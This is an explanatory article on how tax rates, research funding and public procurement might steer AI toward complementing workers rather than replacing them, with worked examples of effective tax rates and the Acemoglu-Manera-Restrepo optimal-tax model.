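# Can tax and procurement policy steer AI toward helping workers rather than replacing them?

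## What it would mean to steer AI toward helping workers

Governments influence which machines and software firms use by taxing wages and equipment at different rates, paying for research, and buying a great deal of technology themselves. Some economists want governments to use these powers deliberately, so that artificial intelligence (AI) complements workers more often than it replaces them. A technology complements workers if it raises the value of what they do, and replaces them if it takes over tasks that employers used to pay them for. In this debate, automation means using machines or software for tasks that people did before.

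People have worried about automation since the Industrial Revolution, when British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds within a few decades. The claim that policy affects how much a country automates is more recent. Part of the argument is that many governments tax wages more heavily than equipment and software, which can make a machine cheaper for a firm than for society.

An insurance claims handler reads a customer's report of a burst pipe, checks it against the policy, estimates the damage, decides what the insurer owes and explains the decision. Suppose the insurer buys access to a large language model, an AI system that has learned from vast amounts of text and produces text in response to instructions. The insurer could have the model assess the claim and issue the payment, replacing the handler in that task. It could instead give handlers the model as a search tool that finds the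 relevant policy clause in seconds, so they do the same work faster. Or handlers could use it to search thousands of old claims and warn particular households that their pipes are likely to fail next winter, which the insurer never did before because it would have taken too long. The model is the same in each case, so the outcome depends on how the insurer chooses to organize the work. Steering means changing the odds that insurers choose one use over another and that developers build tools for it.

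### Five kinds of technology

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) offers a finer classification. It starts from the premise that pay depends largely on expertise, and that expertise earns a good wage only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

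They then sort technologies by how each affects the value of expertise and labor's share of income, the part of the value produced that goes to workers. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
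| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-leveling | A pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a laboratory test | Up for newcomers, possibly down for the specialists they compete with | Up or down |
| Task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics and occupancy sensors, which need skilled installers | Up | Up |

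The "up or down" entries are ambiguous because earnings depend on prices as well as output. An electrician with a better tool installs more cable per hour, but if every electrician has the tool, the price of an installation may fall faster than output rises, and earnings fall with it. In this scheme, only task-creating technology avoids the problem, because it creates demand for skills that few people yet have. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call it the only unambiguously pro-worker kind.

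Few real products fit only one row. The US patent office added AI to the software its examiners use to search for earlier inventions. According to an account of the framework from MIT's Sloan business school, the tool mainly saves labor if examiners do the same work faster, but makes their judgment more valuable if they use the time for deeper analysis. This matters for policy because a tax office can see that a firm bought a software license but cannot easily see whether the software replaced anyone. The same software may save labor in one department of a company and make workers' judgment more valuable in another.

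There is also disagreement about how much the technology lets us choose between helping workers and replacing them. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement in many jobs. They argue that an automated system has to work almost flawlessly, whereas a tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes, as a stethoscope is. This argument relies on AI systems being unreliable, so it weakens as they become more reliable.

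### Displacement and productivity effects

Even plain automation can raise or lower employment, because it affects demand for labor in two ways. Demand falls when tasks pass from people to machines (the displacement effect) and rises when cheaper production lets firms grow (the productivity effect).

Suppose a company processes claims for insurers and charges what each claim costs it, $100, of which $60 is wages. An AI model takes over tasks that account for $20 of those wages, so each claim needs a third less labor. If the model does these tasks for $4, the price of processing a claim falls to $84. The company must then process 50% more claims to keep all its handlers busy. It will hire if the 16% price cut brings in more business than that, and cut jobs if it brings in less. If the model instead costs $19 for the same tasks, handlers lose just as much work per claim, but the price falls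 by only $1 and brings in almost no new business. Economists use the term "so-so automation" for automation that displaces workers but barely lowers costs.

In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) studied French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares one group's change over time with another's over the same period. Employment and sales rose after adoption, and employment grew even in occupations that earlier research had classed as replaceable by AI. However, the study covers years before ChatGPT, and a growing firm may be taking customers from rivals that then cut jobs. In the example above, the processing company might win its extra claims from insurers that close their own claims departments.

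Lower prices also offset some job losses by creating work elsewhere in the economy, as customers spend the savings on other things. Acemoglu and colleagues report that research on the postwar United States tends to find this effect fairly small. They give far more weight to new tasks, noting that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. New tasks have not always gone to the workers affected by automation. After 1980, automation mostly displaced production, clerical and administrative work, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree. In US manufacturing, labor's share of value added fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

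Counting jobs can also miss a decline in relative pay. Employment of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average worker's. Ride-hailing apps probably explain both, since they let many more people do the job without knowing the streets or owning a taxi license.

DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that AI's net effect on employment remains uncertain because the technology spread only recently and only a modest number of firms have adopted it.

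### Young workers' jobs in 2026

Much of the current interest in steering comes from evidence about early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers through June 2026. They found no widespread job loss across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while employment in other occupations grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap, up from 15% a year earlier, comes mainly from reduced hiring.

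The finding most relevant to steering is that employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they use it more to complement their work. In their summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and do not say how much AI caused. The gap shrinks once they account for education, partly predates the wide use of generative AI, and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

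French data show a similar decline in hiring without a fall in total jobs. *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. The trade publication Le Monde Informatique reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. Departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Firms that reported intensive use of AI employed about as many people as other firms did. Fewer departures mean fewer openings for people who have not yet been hired.

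In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study found that the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed to tariffs, immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic as other possible explanations.

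The American and French results are a reason to care about the kind of AI that firms adopt, though the Canadian result leaves the harm uncertain. None of these studies compares places or firms that face different taxes, so they cannot show whether a tax change would have altered hiring.

### Three levers

Governments can change the relative price of labor and capital, the funding of invention, and what they buy themselves. A payroll tax adds to the insurer's cost of employing a handler, and a generous deduction for software lowers the cost of the model, so changing either one affects when replacing the handler saves the insurer money. These price changes affect firms that are choosing among tools already on the market.

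Funding acts earlier, by influencing which tools get built. Public research money could support an AI system that trains junior claims handlers if private developers see more profit in one that settles claims on its own. Johnson thinks the pull toward replacing workers is strong even where it is bad for business. He told MIT Sloan, "Replacing people with machines is just too easy." Acemoglu and colleagues include tax reform and grant-making among nine policy directions.

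Through procurement, governments can set conditions in their contracts for goods and services. A public agency that pays benefits, for example, can buy only systems that let its staff see the reasons for a decision and reverse it. These conditions affect only what the agency buys, unless suppliers sell the same design to private customers.

### Paid work and control

"Helping workers" can refer to two goals, employment (people keep paid work) and control (people keep authority over decisions). Control depends on human oversight, a person's power to understand, check, override or stop an AI system's decisions.

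Workers can keep their jobs but lose control over how they do them. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an "Aviation Maintenance Automator", a system of cameras and sensors on a hard hat that tells an untrained person which part of an aircraft to inspect and which screw to turn. Airlines might employ more technicians than before, at lower pay. But the technicians would be "little more than eyes and hands", and without training, they would have little basis for rejecting a wrong instruction.

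People can also keep control of an AI system that replaces most of the workers who did the job. An insurer might let a model settle nearly all its claims and lay off 48 of its 50 handlers, while giving the two senior handlers who remain the time, records and authority to reverse any decision and to switch the system off.

A tool can also preserve workers' control without guaranteeing their jobs. The French company Schneider Electric built an assistant that drafts maintenance reports for engineers, who can change its recommendations before the reports go out. It reportedly halved the average time per report. Whether the company still needs as many engineers depends on how much more maintenance work it wins, which is the productivity effect again.

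Taxes and purchasing rules do not protect workers' jobs and their authority equally. A tax that makes the claims model more expensive may save some handlers' jobs, but it does not give them the power to overrule the model. A purchasing rule that requires human review may protect that power, but an agency could still cut its staff to the few reviewers the rule requires.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

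Claims about these policies rest on several kinds of research. An economic model works out what follows from stated assumptions, such as how much a robot tax would raise total welfare if firms and workers respond in a given way. It can examine policies that no country has tried, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions about those responses. A natural experiment compares firms affected by a real policy change with firms that were not. It can show what the change caused in the affected firms if both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, but it gives much weaker evidence about the whole economy or a policy of a different size. In a controlled experiment, researchers assign people to conditions at random, for example by giving AI advice to some claims handlers and not others. This gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but usually only for a short task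 whose participants know they are in a study.

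## How differently the tax code treats workers and machines

Firms compare the after-tax costs of workers and machines, and headline tax rates are a poor guide to both. US corporations pay 21% of their profits in federal tax, but deductions can cut the tax on a new machine to zero or below. Economists therefore estimate an effective tax rate, the share of the return to labor or capital that taxes take after all rules and deductions. US estimates generally put the rate on labor well above the rate on software and equipment. But this gap makes machines cheaper by much less than the percentages suggest, and for a firm that rents its AI, most of the gap comes from taxes on labor.

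### The yearly cost of a machine

The user cost of capital is what a firm must earn from a machine each year to break even. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson set out the standard way of calculating it in 1967. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, still builds on their method in *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025). Without tax credits, the user cost of each dollar of equipment is

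(r + δ)(1 − τz) / (1 − τ)

where

- r is the yearly return that the firm's investors require,
- δ (delta) is depreciation, the share of its value that the machine loses each year,
- τ (tau) is the tax rate on profits,
- z is the present value of the tax deductions the firm gets for each dollar it spends on the machine. Present value means that later deductions count for less, because money in hand today can earn interest.

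Without taxes, the machine would only have to earn r + δ, enough to pay investors and make up for wear. Deductions lower the machine's after-tax price, so the formula multiplies by 1 − τz. The tax also takes a share of what the machine earns, so the formula divides by 1 − τ to get the earnings needed before tax.

Suppose an insurer buys a $1,000 server that loses 20% of its value a year, and the insurer's investors require a 5% return. Without taxes, the server would have to earn $250 in its first year. With a 21% profit tax, that amount depends on how quickly the insurer can deduct the $1,000.

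| When the insurer deducts the cost | z | What the server must earn | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the server loses value | 0.80 | $263 | 21% |
| In five equal yearly parts, starting at once | 0.91 | $256 | 11% |
| All at once (expensing) | 1 | $250 | 0% |

The effective rate in the last column is the gap between the return before tax and the return to investors, as a share of the return before tax. In the first row, the server earns $263 and loses $200 of its value, which leaves a return before tax of $63. Investors receive $50 of that, and the remaining $13 is 21% of $63.

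When z = 1, the two tax terms in the formula cancel, so the profit tax drops out. The government gives up $210 in tax when the insurer buys the server, then collects 21% of what the server earns. The insurer has put in $790 and keeps 79% of the earnings, so its rate of return is the same as without the tax. This is true of an investment that only just breaks even, but if the server is very profitable, the government still collects 21% of the extra profit. Shareholders also pay tax on dividends and capital gains, so the Congressional Research Service puts the full rate on software that a corporation funds with its shareholders' money at 7.8%.

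Borrowing can push the effective tax rate below zero, because firms deduct interest too. If the insurer borrows the $1,000 at 5%, deducting the $50 of yearly interest cuts its tax by $10.50, so the loan costs it 3.95% after tax. With expensing, the server has to earn only 3.95% after depreciation, less than the 5% the lender receives. If the lender pays no tax on the interest, the effective rate is (3.95 − 5)/3.95, or about −27%. In practice lenders pay some tax, but not much, partly because tax-free retirement accounts receive much of the interest. The Congressional Research Service estimates a rate of −23.3% for software that corporations buy with borrowed money.

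### The tax on a wage

Firms have always been able to deduct wages in the year they pay them, so the profit tax cancels out for labor just as it does for an expensed machine. Wages are still subject to payroll and income taxes. An American employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on top of most wages, and the worker pays another 7.65% out of the wage.

A claims handler with a $50,000 salary costs the insurer $53,825 once employer payroll tax is included. If software can do the same work for $52,000 a year, the insurer saves $1,825 by switching, even though the software costs $2,000 more than the handler's salary. Deducting both costs from taxable profit shrinks the saving to about $1,440. Unless the handler's time was worth less than the salary, society is worse off, because the same work now takes $2,000 more in resources.

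This assumes that the insurer bears the payroll tax, but employers may instead pass it on to workers through lower wages. If a handler would earn $50,000 without the tax, and people would work the same amount whatever their take-home pay, the wage would fall to about $46,450. The employer's tax would bring the total cost back to $50,000, so the insurer would keep the handler at the lower wage rather than buy the $52,000 software.

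Workers and employers probably share the tax. In this example, the software is cheaper only if the wage stays above about $48,300, so the handler keeps the job if the wage falls by roughly half as much as it would if workers bore the whole tax. How far wages fall depends partly on how much less people work when their pay drops. Employers cannot pass the tax on to minimum-wage workers by cutting their pay, so a payroll tax is more likely to encourage automation of the lowest-paid work.

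The switch also costs the government money. Until the handler finds another job, it loses $3,825 from the employer, the same amount from the handler, and the handler's income tax. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, so revenue is at risk if AI moves income from wages to profits. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, expect AI's gains to flow largely to owners of capital, whose income is already taxed more lightly than wages.

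### Effective rates from 2000 to 2018

The best-known comparison of taxes on workers and machines is *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020). For labor, it counts both halves of the payroll tax (15.3%) and about 10% in income tax, the average for people outside the top 5% of earners. It also allows for health insurance and other benefits, which workers seem to value at about 65 cents for every dollar their employer spends. The resulting effective rate is 25.5%. People who take a job may also lose public benefits, and counting that loss as a tax adds 8 points, for a rate of 33.5%. Both rates may be somewhat too high because they treat the whole payroll tax as a loss to the worker, when part of it earns the worker a public pension.

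They calculated tax rates on capital separately for software, equipment and buildings, for different types of company, and for money from shareholders and from lenders. They then averaged the results, weighting them by how much firms invest in each way. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000 and 10% in the 2010s, and it fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

About half of the decline up to the 2010s came from bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct a large part of an investment in the first year. Congress introduced it in 2002 as a stimulus measure at 30% of the cost, later raised it to 50%, and allowed 100% in 2010 and 2011. The 2017 reform restored the 100% rate from 2018. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo used these estimates in a model in which the tax code causes firms to automate too much. The estimates themselves describe only American tax rules, and the gap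 could be quite different in a country with higher payroll taxes or slower deductions.

Comparing 25.5% with 5% also makes the gap look larger than it is for a firm choosing between a worker and a machine, because the labor rate applies to everything the firm spends on a worker, while the capital rate applies only to the return after depreciation. For the insurer's server, that return is $50 of a yearly cost of $250. If the government taxed it at 25.5% as well, the server would have to earn about $267 a year instead of $250, or 7% more. The same rate on labor makes a worker cost the firm about 34% more than the worker receives. So raising the tax on machines until the two rates match would change the price of a server by a few percent, and most of the difference in tax per dollar spent would remain. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo say they could have measured taxes against the return before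 depreciation, but chose the return after it because research on how savers respond to taxes uses that measure.

### Postponed taxes

Expensing changes when a firm takes its deductions but not how much it deducts in total. A firm that deducts the whole server this year has nothing left to deduct later, so it pays more tax in the following years. In a comment on the 2020 paper, the economist Eric Zwick argued that the firm gains only the time value of the postponed tax, and that this was small in a decade of low interest rates. For the $1,000 server, expensing instead of deducting the cost in five equal parts is worth about $19 at 5% interest and about $8 at 2%. Zwick noted that, in official forecasts, the 2017 reform's faster deductions cost less than a tenth as much over ten years as its cut in the corporate tax rate.

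The user-cost formula already allows for this, because z is a present value. Zwick's more specific concern was the profit tax rate used in the formula. Because many corporations pay less than the statutory rate, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo instead divided corporate tax revenue by corporate profits. But when Congress allows large write-offs, tax payments fall for a few years and rise again later, so this ratio can understate the tax burden over a machine's life. The published paper subtracts depreciation allowances from profits before calculating the ratio, which should remove some of the distortion. In 2014 the Congressional Budget Office estimated higher effective rates because it used the statutory rate and left out bonus depreciation.

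Zwick agreed that taxes on capital have fallen over time, and he was more confident in the direction of the paper's results than in their size. But he doubted that current rules favor equipment much more than those of the early 1980s did, when firms received fast deductions as well as an investment tax credit, which permanently reduced their tax bills.

### The 2025 tax law

The 2017 reform allowed full expensing only through 2022. After that, the share firms could deduct at once fell by 20 points a year, to 40% in 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 restored 100% expensing and made it permanent. It also lets firms deduct domestic research costs at once, including the cost of developing their own software, which they previously had to spread over five years. And it loosened the limit on interest deductions, which makes borrowing more attractive.

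*Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, compares the rates before and after. In the first two columns, about a third of the money is borrowed, the usual share for corporations.

| Investment by a corporation | Before the law | After the law | After, all from shareholders | After, all from lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
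| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | 9.3% | −21.2% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% | −30.3% | −146.4% |
| Workers' firm-specific skills | 1.9% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.8% | 2.8% |

The rate on packaged software fell by about 18 percentage points. It now equals the rate on firm-specific skills, whose cost companies could already deduct immediately. Before the law, the profit tax favored training over software. Training is still taxed more overall, because much of its cost is wages for trainers and trainees, which are subject to payroll tax.

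Research has the lowest rate because firms receive a tax credit for it in addition to the deduction. This applies to research of any kind, so a company gets the same treatment for developing software that replaces claims handlers as for software that helps them.

Here too, a large change in the rate changes the cost only slightly. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law's expensing rules reduced the user cost of business capital by 2.3% in 2025, which would raise investment by about 1.4%.

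### Data centers

Among ordinary equipment, computers matter most to AI and have the lowest recent estimate of the effective tax rate. Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center put it at −46%, an estimate economist Kyle Pomerleau discusses in *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)* (2026). Under the definition used here, at that rate, a computer earning 3.4% a year before tax would give savers 5% after tax. If the computer lost 20% of its value each year, its yearly cost would be about 6% lower than in a world without taxes. The discount would be smaller for computers that lose value faster, because the subsidy applies to the return, not to depreciation.

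Companies that borrow to build data centers benefit most from these rules. *The tax code already has an AI policy*, a November 2026 paper from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warns that the subsidy for corporate borrowing encourages companies to build data centers with debt and adds to financial risk.

Public debate has focused more on the taxes that large technology companies pay in a given year. Ramzanali lists federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, using figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favors higher taxes on corporations. These are average rates, calculated by dividing one year's tax by that year's profits, so they mix the effects of old and new investments. The rates in the table above apply only to the next investment a firm makes.

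Zwick's objection is stronger against these figures than against the user-cost estimates. Faler (2026) reports in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* that payments have dropped while profits have risen sharply, largely because of spending on chips and data centers. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that supports expensing, expects tax payments to look unusually low in the near term because firms now take their deductions up front. Firms will pay some of the missing tax later. But a company whose spending grows every year gets new deductions to replace the ones it has used up, so it can keep postponing the tax until its spending levels off.

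Tax credits reduce a company's tax rather than postponing it. *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* (ITEP) reports that Meta claims the research credit on equipment for its AI data centers. Gioino (2026) reports in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* that senators have asked the company to explain why, and that Meta says the facilities require real experimentation.

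### Firms that rent AI

An insurer can use a large language model by paying a monthly subscription, without buying a data center. The subscription is a running cost, like rent or electricity, so the insurer deducts the fee in the year it pays it. If the $52,000 software in the earlier example is a subscription, the insurer deducts the whole $52,000 at once, as it would the handler's salary and payroll tax. It could do this even without expensing, because it has not bought an asset that loses value over several years.

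Defenders of expensing use a similar comparison to argue that the tax code does not favor machines. Watson points out in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* that firms deduct labor costs immediately, so expensing only gives capital the same treatment. The Tax Foundation, where Watson works, has used this argument against recent proposals to tax AI. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also rejects the claim that the code undertaxes capital.

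Watson is right that, under the profit tax, expensing removes a disadvantage that machines had compared with workers when a firm spends its shareholders' money. But the argument leaves out payroll and income taxes, which apply to the handler and have no equivalent for the software, and the extra help that firms get when they borrow or claim the research credit. Watson also cites the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that labor taxes were only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018. That comparison uses average rates on all capital, so it is a poor guide to the taxes on software and equipment, which the tax code treats better than most buildings.

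For the insurer with a subscription, then, the tax advantage of AI comes mainly from the taxes on its handlers. Ending expensing would not change how the insurer deducts the fee, but it could raise the fee. Suppose servers account for half of the $52,000, and tax rules make servers 6% cheaper. Without those rules, the provider's costs would rise by about $1,700, and the insurer would pay that much more if the provider passed on the full increase. The payroll tax on the handler is $3,825, more than twice as much.

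The fee may respond even less where the provider has no profits to tax. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Such companies have to carry the loss from a large deduction forward to a year when they make money. The immediate benefit goes to profitable companies that own data centers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and reaches AI developers and their customers only if those owners charge less for computing power.

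## A model in which the tax code causes too much automation

Different tax rates on labor and equipment might be the least harmful way to raise revenue, so a gap between them does not prove that firms automate too much. To show that they do, economists have to work out what the best taxes would be and how firms would respond to them. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo did this with a model of the US economy. They concluded that the United States taxes labor too much and capital too little, that firms therefore automate tasks people should still be doing, and that the best taxes would raise employment by about 4%. Their result depends heavily on how much less people save when the government taxes their returns, and economists disagree about that.

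### Tasks and the cutoff

Production in the model is a range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. Either workers or capital can do any task, but workers' advantage over capital grows with the task's number. At an insurer, copying names and dates from a claim form might be near the low end, and negotiating with an angry customer near the high end. Firms give each task to whichever does it more cheaply, so capital does every task below some cutoff, θ (theta), and workers do every task above it. More automation means a higher θ.

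A task far below the cutoff might cost $30 with software and $100 with a handler. The saving shrinks for tasks closer to the cutoff, and at the cutoff the two cost the same. Automating the last tasks therefore saves firms very little, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so automation" in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019).

Better capital in tasks that machines already do helps workers. If the insurer's software retrieves old claims faster, no handler loses a task and each can settle more claims. In the model, automation moves the cutoff, while this kind of investment adds capital below it. A tax on all capital discourages both kinds of investment.

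The model has a single type of household, which decides how much to work and how much to save, and its saving determines the supply of capital. With only one type of household, the model leaves out inequality between workers, which is the usual reason for proposing robot taxes. A labor market friction keeps wages above the lowest that people would accept, for example because workers bargain or employers pay extra to motivate staff. At those wages, more people want jobs than firms will hire, so employment is too low even without taxes.

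### The optimal tax rates

Suppose the government has to raise a fixed amount of revenue and wants to leave the household as well off as possible. The best tax rates on capital (τk) and labor (τl) then satisfy

τk / (1 − τk) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × (1 / εk)

τl / (1 − τl) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × (1 / εl) − ϱ / (1 + μ)

where

- εk and εl (epsilon) are the supply elasticities of capital and labor, the percentage by which supply rises when people keep 1% more of their return or wage,
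- μ (mu) is the social value of an extra dollar of public revenue,
- ϱ (rho) is the labor-market friction, the share of the wage that exceeds what people would accept.

The first line is the inverse-elasticity rule, which says that the more elastic the supply of capital or labor, the lower the tax on it should be. Taxes do harm by discouraging people from saving or working, so the government should rely more on the tax that changes behavior less. If the supply of capital were infinitely elastic, the formula would give a capital tax of zero. The second line applies the same rule to labor, then subtracts a term for the friction. Because employment is already too low, the government should tax work less than the rule alone suggests.

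Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo set the elasticities at 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor, and the friction at 0.15. Given US government revenue in the 2010s, μ is about 0.31, so μ/(1 + μ) is 0.236. For capital, 0.236/0.65 = 0.363, which corresponds to a tax rate of 26.65%. For labor, 0.236/0.7 = 0.337. Subtracting 0.115 for the friction leaves 0.223, which corresponds to a tax rate of 18.22%. The actual rates in the 2010s were about 10% on software and equipment and 25.5% on labor.

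Most of the difference between the two optimal rates comes from the friction. The two elasticities are so close that, without the friction, the optimal rates would also be close, at a little over 20% each if they had to raise the same revenue.

### Why optimal taxes make an automation tax unnecessary

If the government sets both taxes at these levels, it has no reason to interfere with the cutoff. The lower tax on labor already compensates for the friction, so the prices firms face reflect what labor and capital are worth to society. The cheaper option for an insurer is then also the better one for society, and a special tax on automation would only make claims more expensive to process. This matches a classic result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees (1971), who showed that a government with well-chosen taxes on what people buy and supply should not also distort how firms produce.

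### What changes when taxes favor machines

The conclusion changes if the tax on labor is too high and the tax on capital too low. Suppose an insurer can pay $100 for a handler to check photographs of water damage, or $99 for software to do it. It chooses the software to save $1. If it had chosen the handler, taxes at 25.5% would have taken $25.50 and left the handler $74.50. Because of the friction, the handler would have accepted 15% less than that, or about $63. Hiring the handler would therefore have made the government and the handler together about $37 better off, after subtracting the value of the handler's time. A 10% tax on the software's return brings in only about $2 if the return is a fifth of the yearly cost, as it is for the insurer's server.

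Giving the task back to the handler would cost the insurer $1 and bring others a net gain of up to $35. This is why Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo conclude that slightly less automation would raise welfare. The last automated tasks save so little that returning them to workers barely lowers productivity, and the benefit of an extra job is larger than that loss.

The $35 figure assumes that the handler would otherwise be out of work. If the handler would have found another job at the same pay the next day, returning the task would cost $1 and gain nothing. In the model, the extra demand for labor raises wages and draws some more people into work, so the gain applies to only part of the labor involved. The result also has little bearing on tasks where automation saves a lot. If software could check the photographs for $40, the $60 saving would outweigh even the full gain from employing the handler.

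### When labor taxes cannot fall

Congress may be unwilling to cut the payroll tax, which pays for public pensions. It could instead raise taxes on capital to match those on labor, but in the model, a different policy is often better. A higher general capital tax would discourage both the marginal automation that displaces workers and the faster claims database that helps handlers do their jobs.

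The better combination is an automation tax, which is an extra tax on capital only in tasks where people still have the advantage, and a lower tax on all other capital. In some cases the best general rate is negative, meaning a subsidy. An automation tax also helps if the government can cut labor taxes but cannot raise capital taxes, perhaps because it fears that investors would move their money abroad. A robot tax is different because it applies to every robot, including those doing work that people do badly.

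### Results for the US economy

The size of these effects depends on how quickly people's advantage grows from one task to the next, because this determines how far the cutoff moves when prices change. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo chose a value that reproduces an estimate by the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that a 10% fall in the cost of capital lowers labor's share of income by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points in the long run. They based the size of the friction on evidence that people who lose their jobs earn 5% to 25% less for a long time afterward.

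| | Taxes in the 2010s | Optimal taxes | Automation tax only | Automation tax and lower capital tax | Automation tax and lower labor tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | 10% | 26.65% | 10% | 8.39% | 10% |
| Tax on labor | 25.5% | 18.22% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.89% |
| Automation tax | None | None | 10.15% | 12.9% | 13.07% |
| Share of tasks done by capital | 27.6% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 26.5% | 26.4% |
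| Change in employment | | +4.02% | +1.14% | +1.59% | +1.96% |
| Labor's share of income | 56.0% | 56.8% | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| Change in net output | | +0.44% | −0.10% | +0.16% | +0.20% |
| Change in welfare | | +0.38% | +0.09% | +0.14% | +0.18% |

Optimal taxes and the automation tax reduce automation by similar amounts, but optimal taxes raise employment more than three times as much. Most of the employment gain under optimal taxes therefore comes from the lower tax on labor rather than from reduced automation.

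The change in welfare is the percentage rise in household consumption that would make people equally better off. It is small even for optimal taxes, because people who work more give up time they value, and each additional job adds less to welfare as employment nears its best level. With the 33.5% labor tax rate, which counts lost public benefits, the gain in employment rises to 6.07% and the gain in welfare to 0.81%. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also let people in the model train more when they keep more of their wages. This makes labor supply more elastic, so the optimal labor tax falls to 16.9% and the optimal capital tax rises to 29.21%.

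The calibration probably overstates how much a tax on capital would slow the adoption of software. The model uses the whole economy's capital, which loses only 5.5% of its value a year, so the return to investors makes up about 59% of capital's yearly cost. The return made up 20% of the yearly cost of the insurer's server. A given tax on the return therefore raises the cost of the model's capital about three times as much as the cost of the server.

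### Two tasks under the automation tax

With the 10.15% automation tax, firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15%. For example, if paying a handler to do a task costs $100, a firm automates it only if that saves more than $10.15.

- Software can do the first task for $95, a saving of 5%. The tax adds roughly $10, which makes the software more expensive than the handler, so the handler keeps the task. Society uses about $5 more in resources than it would have with the software.
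- Software can do the second task for $80, a saving of 20%. This task is below the new cutoff, where the automation tax does not apply, so the insurer automates it and pays $80.

The tax itself raises no money in the model, because firms do not automate the tasks it covers. Government revenue still rises by 1.41%, since people earn more and pay taxes on those earnings. In practice, a tax office would have to know how much the software saves on each task.

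### The cost of creating jobs with tax cuts

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also used the model to compare the tax cuts on software and equipment between 2000 and the mid-2010s with other tax changes that would have cost the government the same amount. In the model, those cuts raised employment by 1.01%, at about $163,000 in lost revenue per job. Cutting the labor tax to 21.09% instead would have raised employment by 3.56%, at about $46,000 per job. A slightly larger cut in capital taxes, combined with an 11.42% automation tax, would have raised it by 2.43%, at about $67,000 per job.

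Even in this model, cheaper capital increased employment overall. Firms automated more tasks, but they also produced more and hired more people for the remaining work. The tax cuts compare badly with the alternatives because some of the money paid for displacing workers.

### How easily people supply capital

The direction of these results depends on the elasticity of capital supply. If people save much less when the government taxes their returns, a low tax on capital may be right. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo derived a condition for when a tax system is biased against labor. With their other values unchanged, this condition gives the highest capital supply elasticity at which the bias persists for each set of tax rates.

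| Effective tax on capital | Labor taxed at 25.5% | Labor taxed at 33.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the 2010s) | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 5% (after the 2017 reform) | 5.9 | 7.9 |

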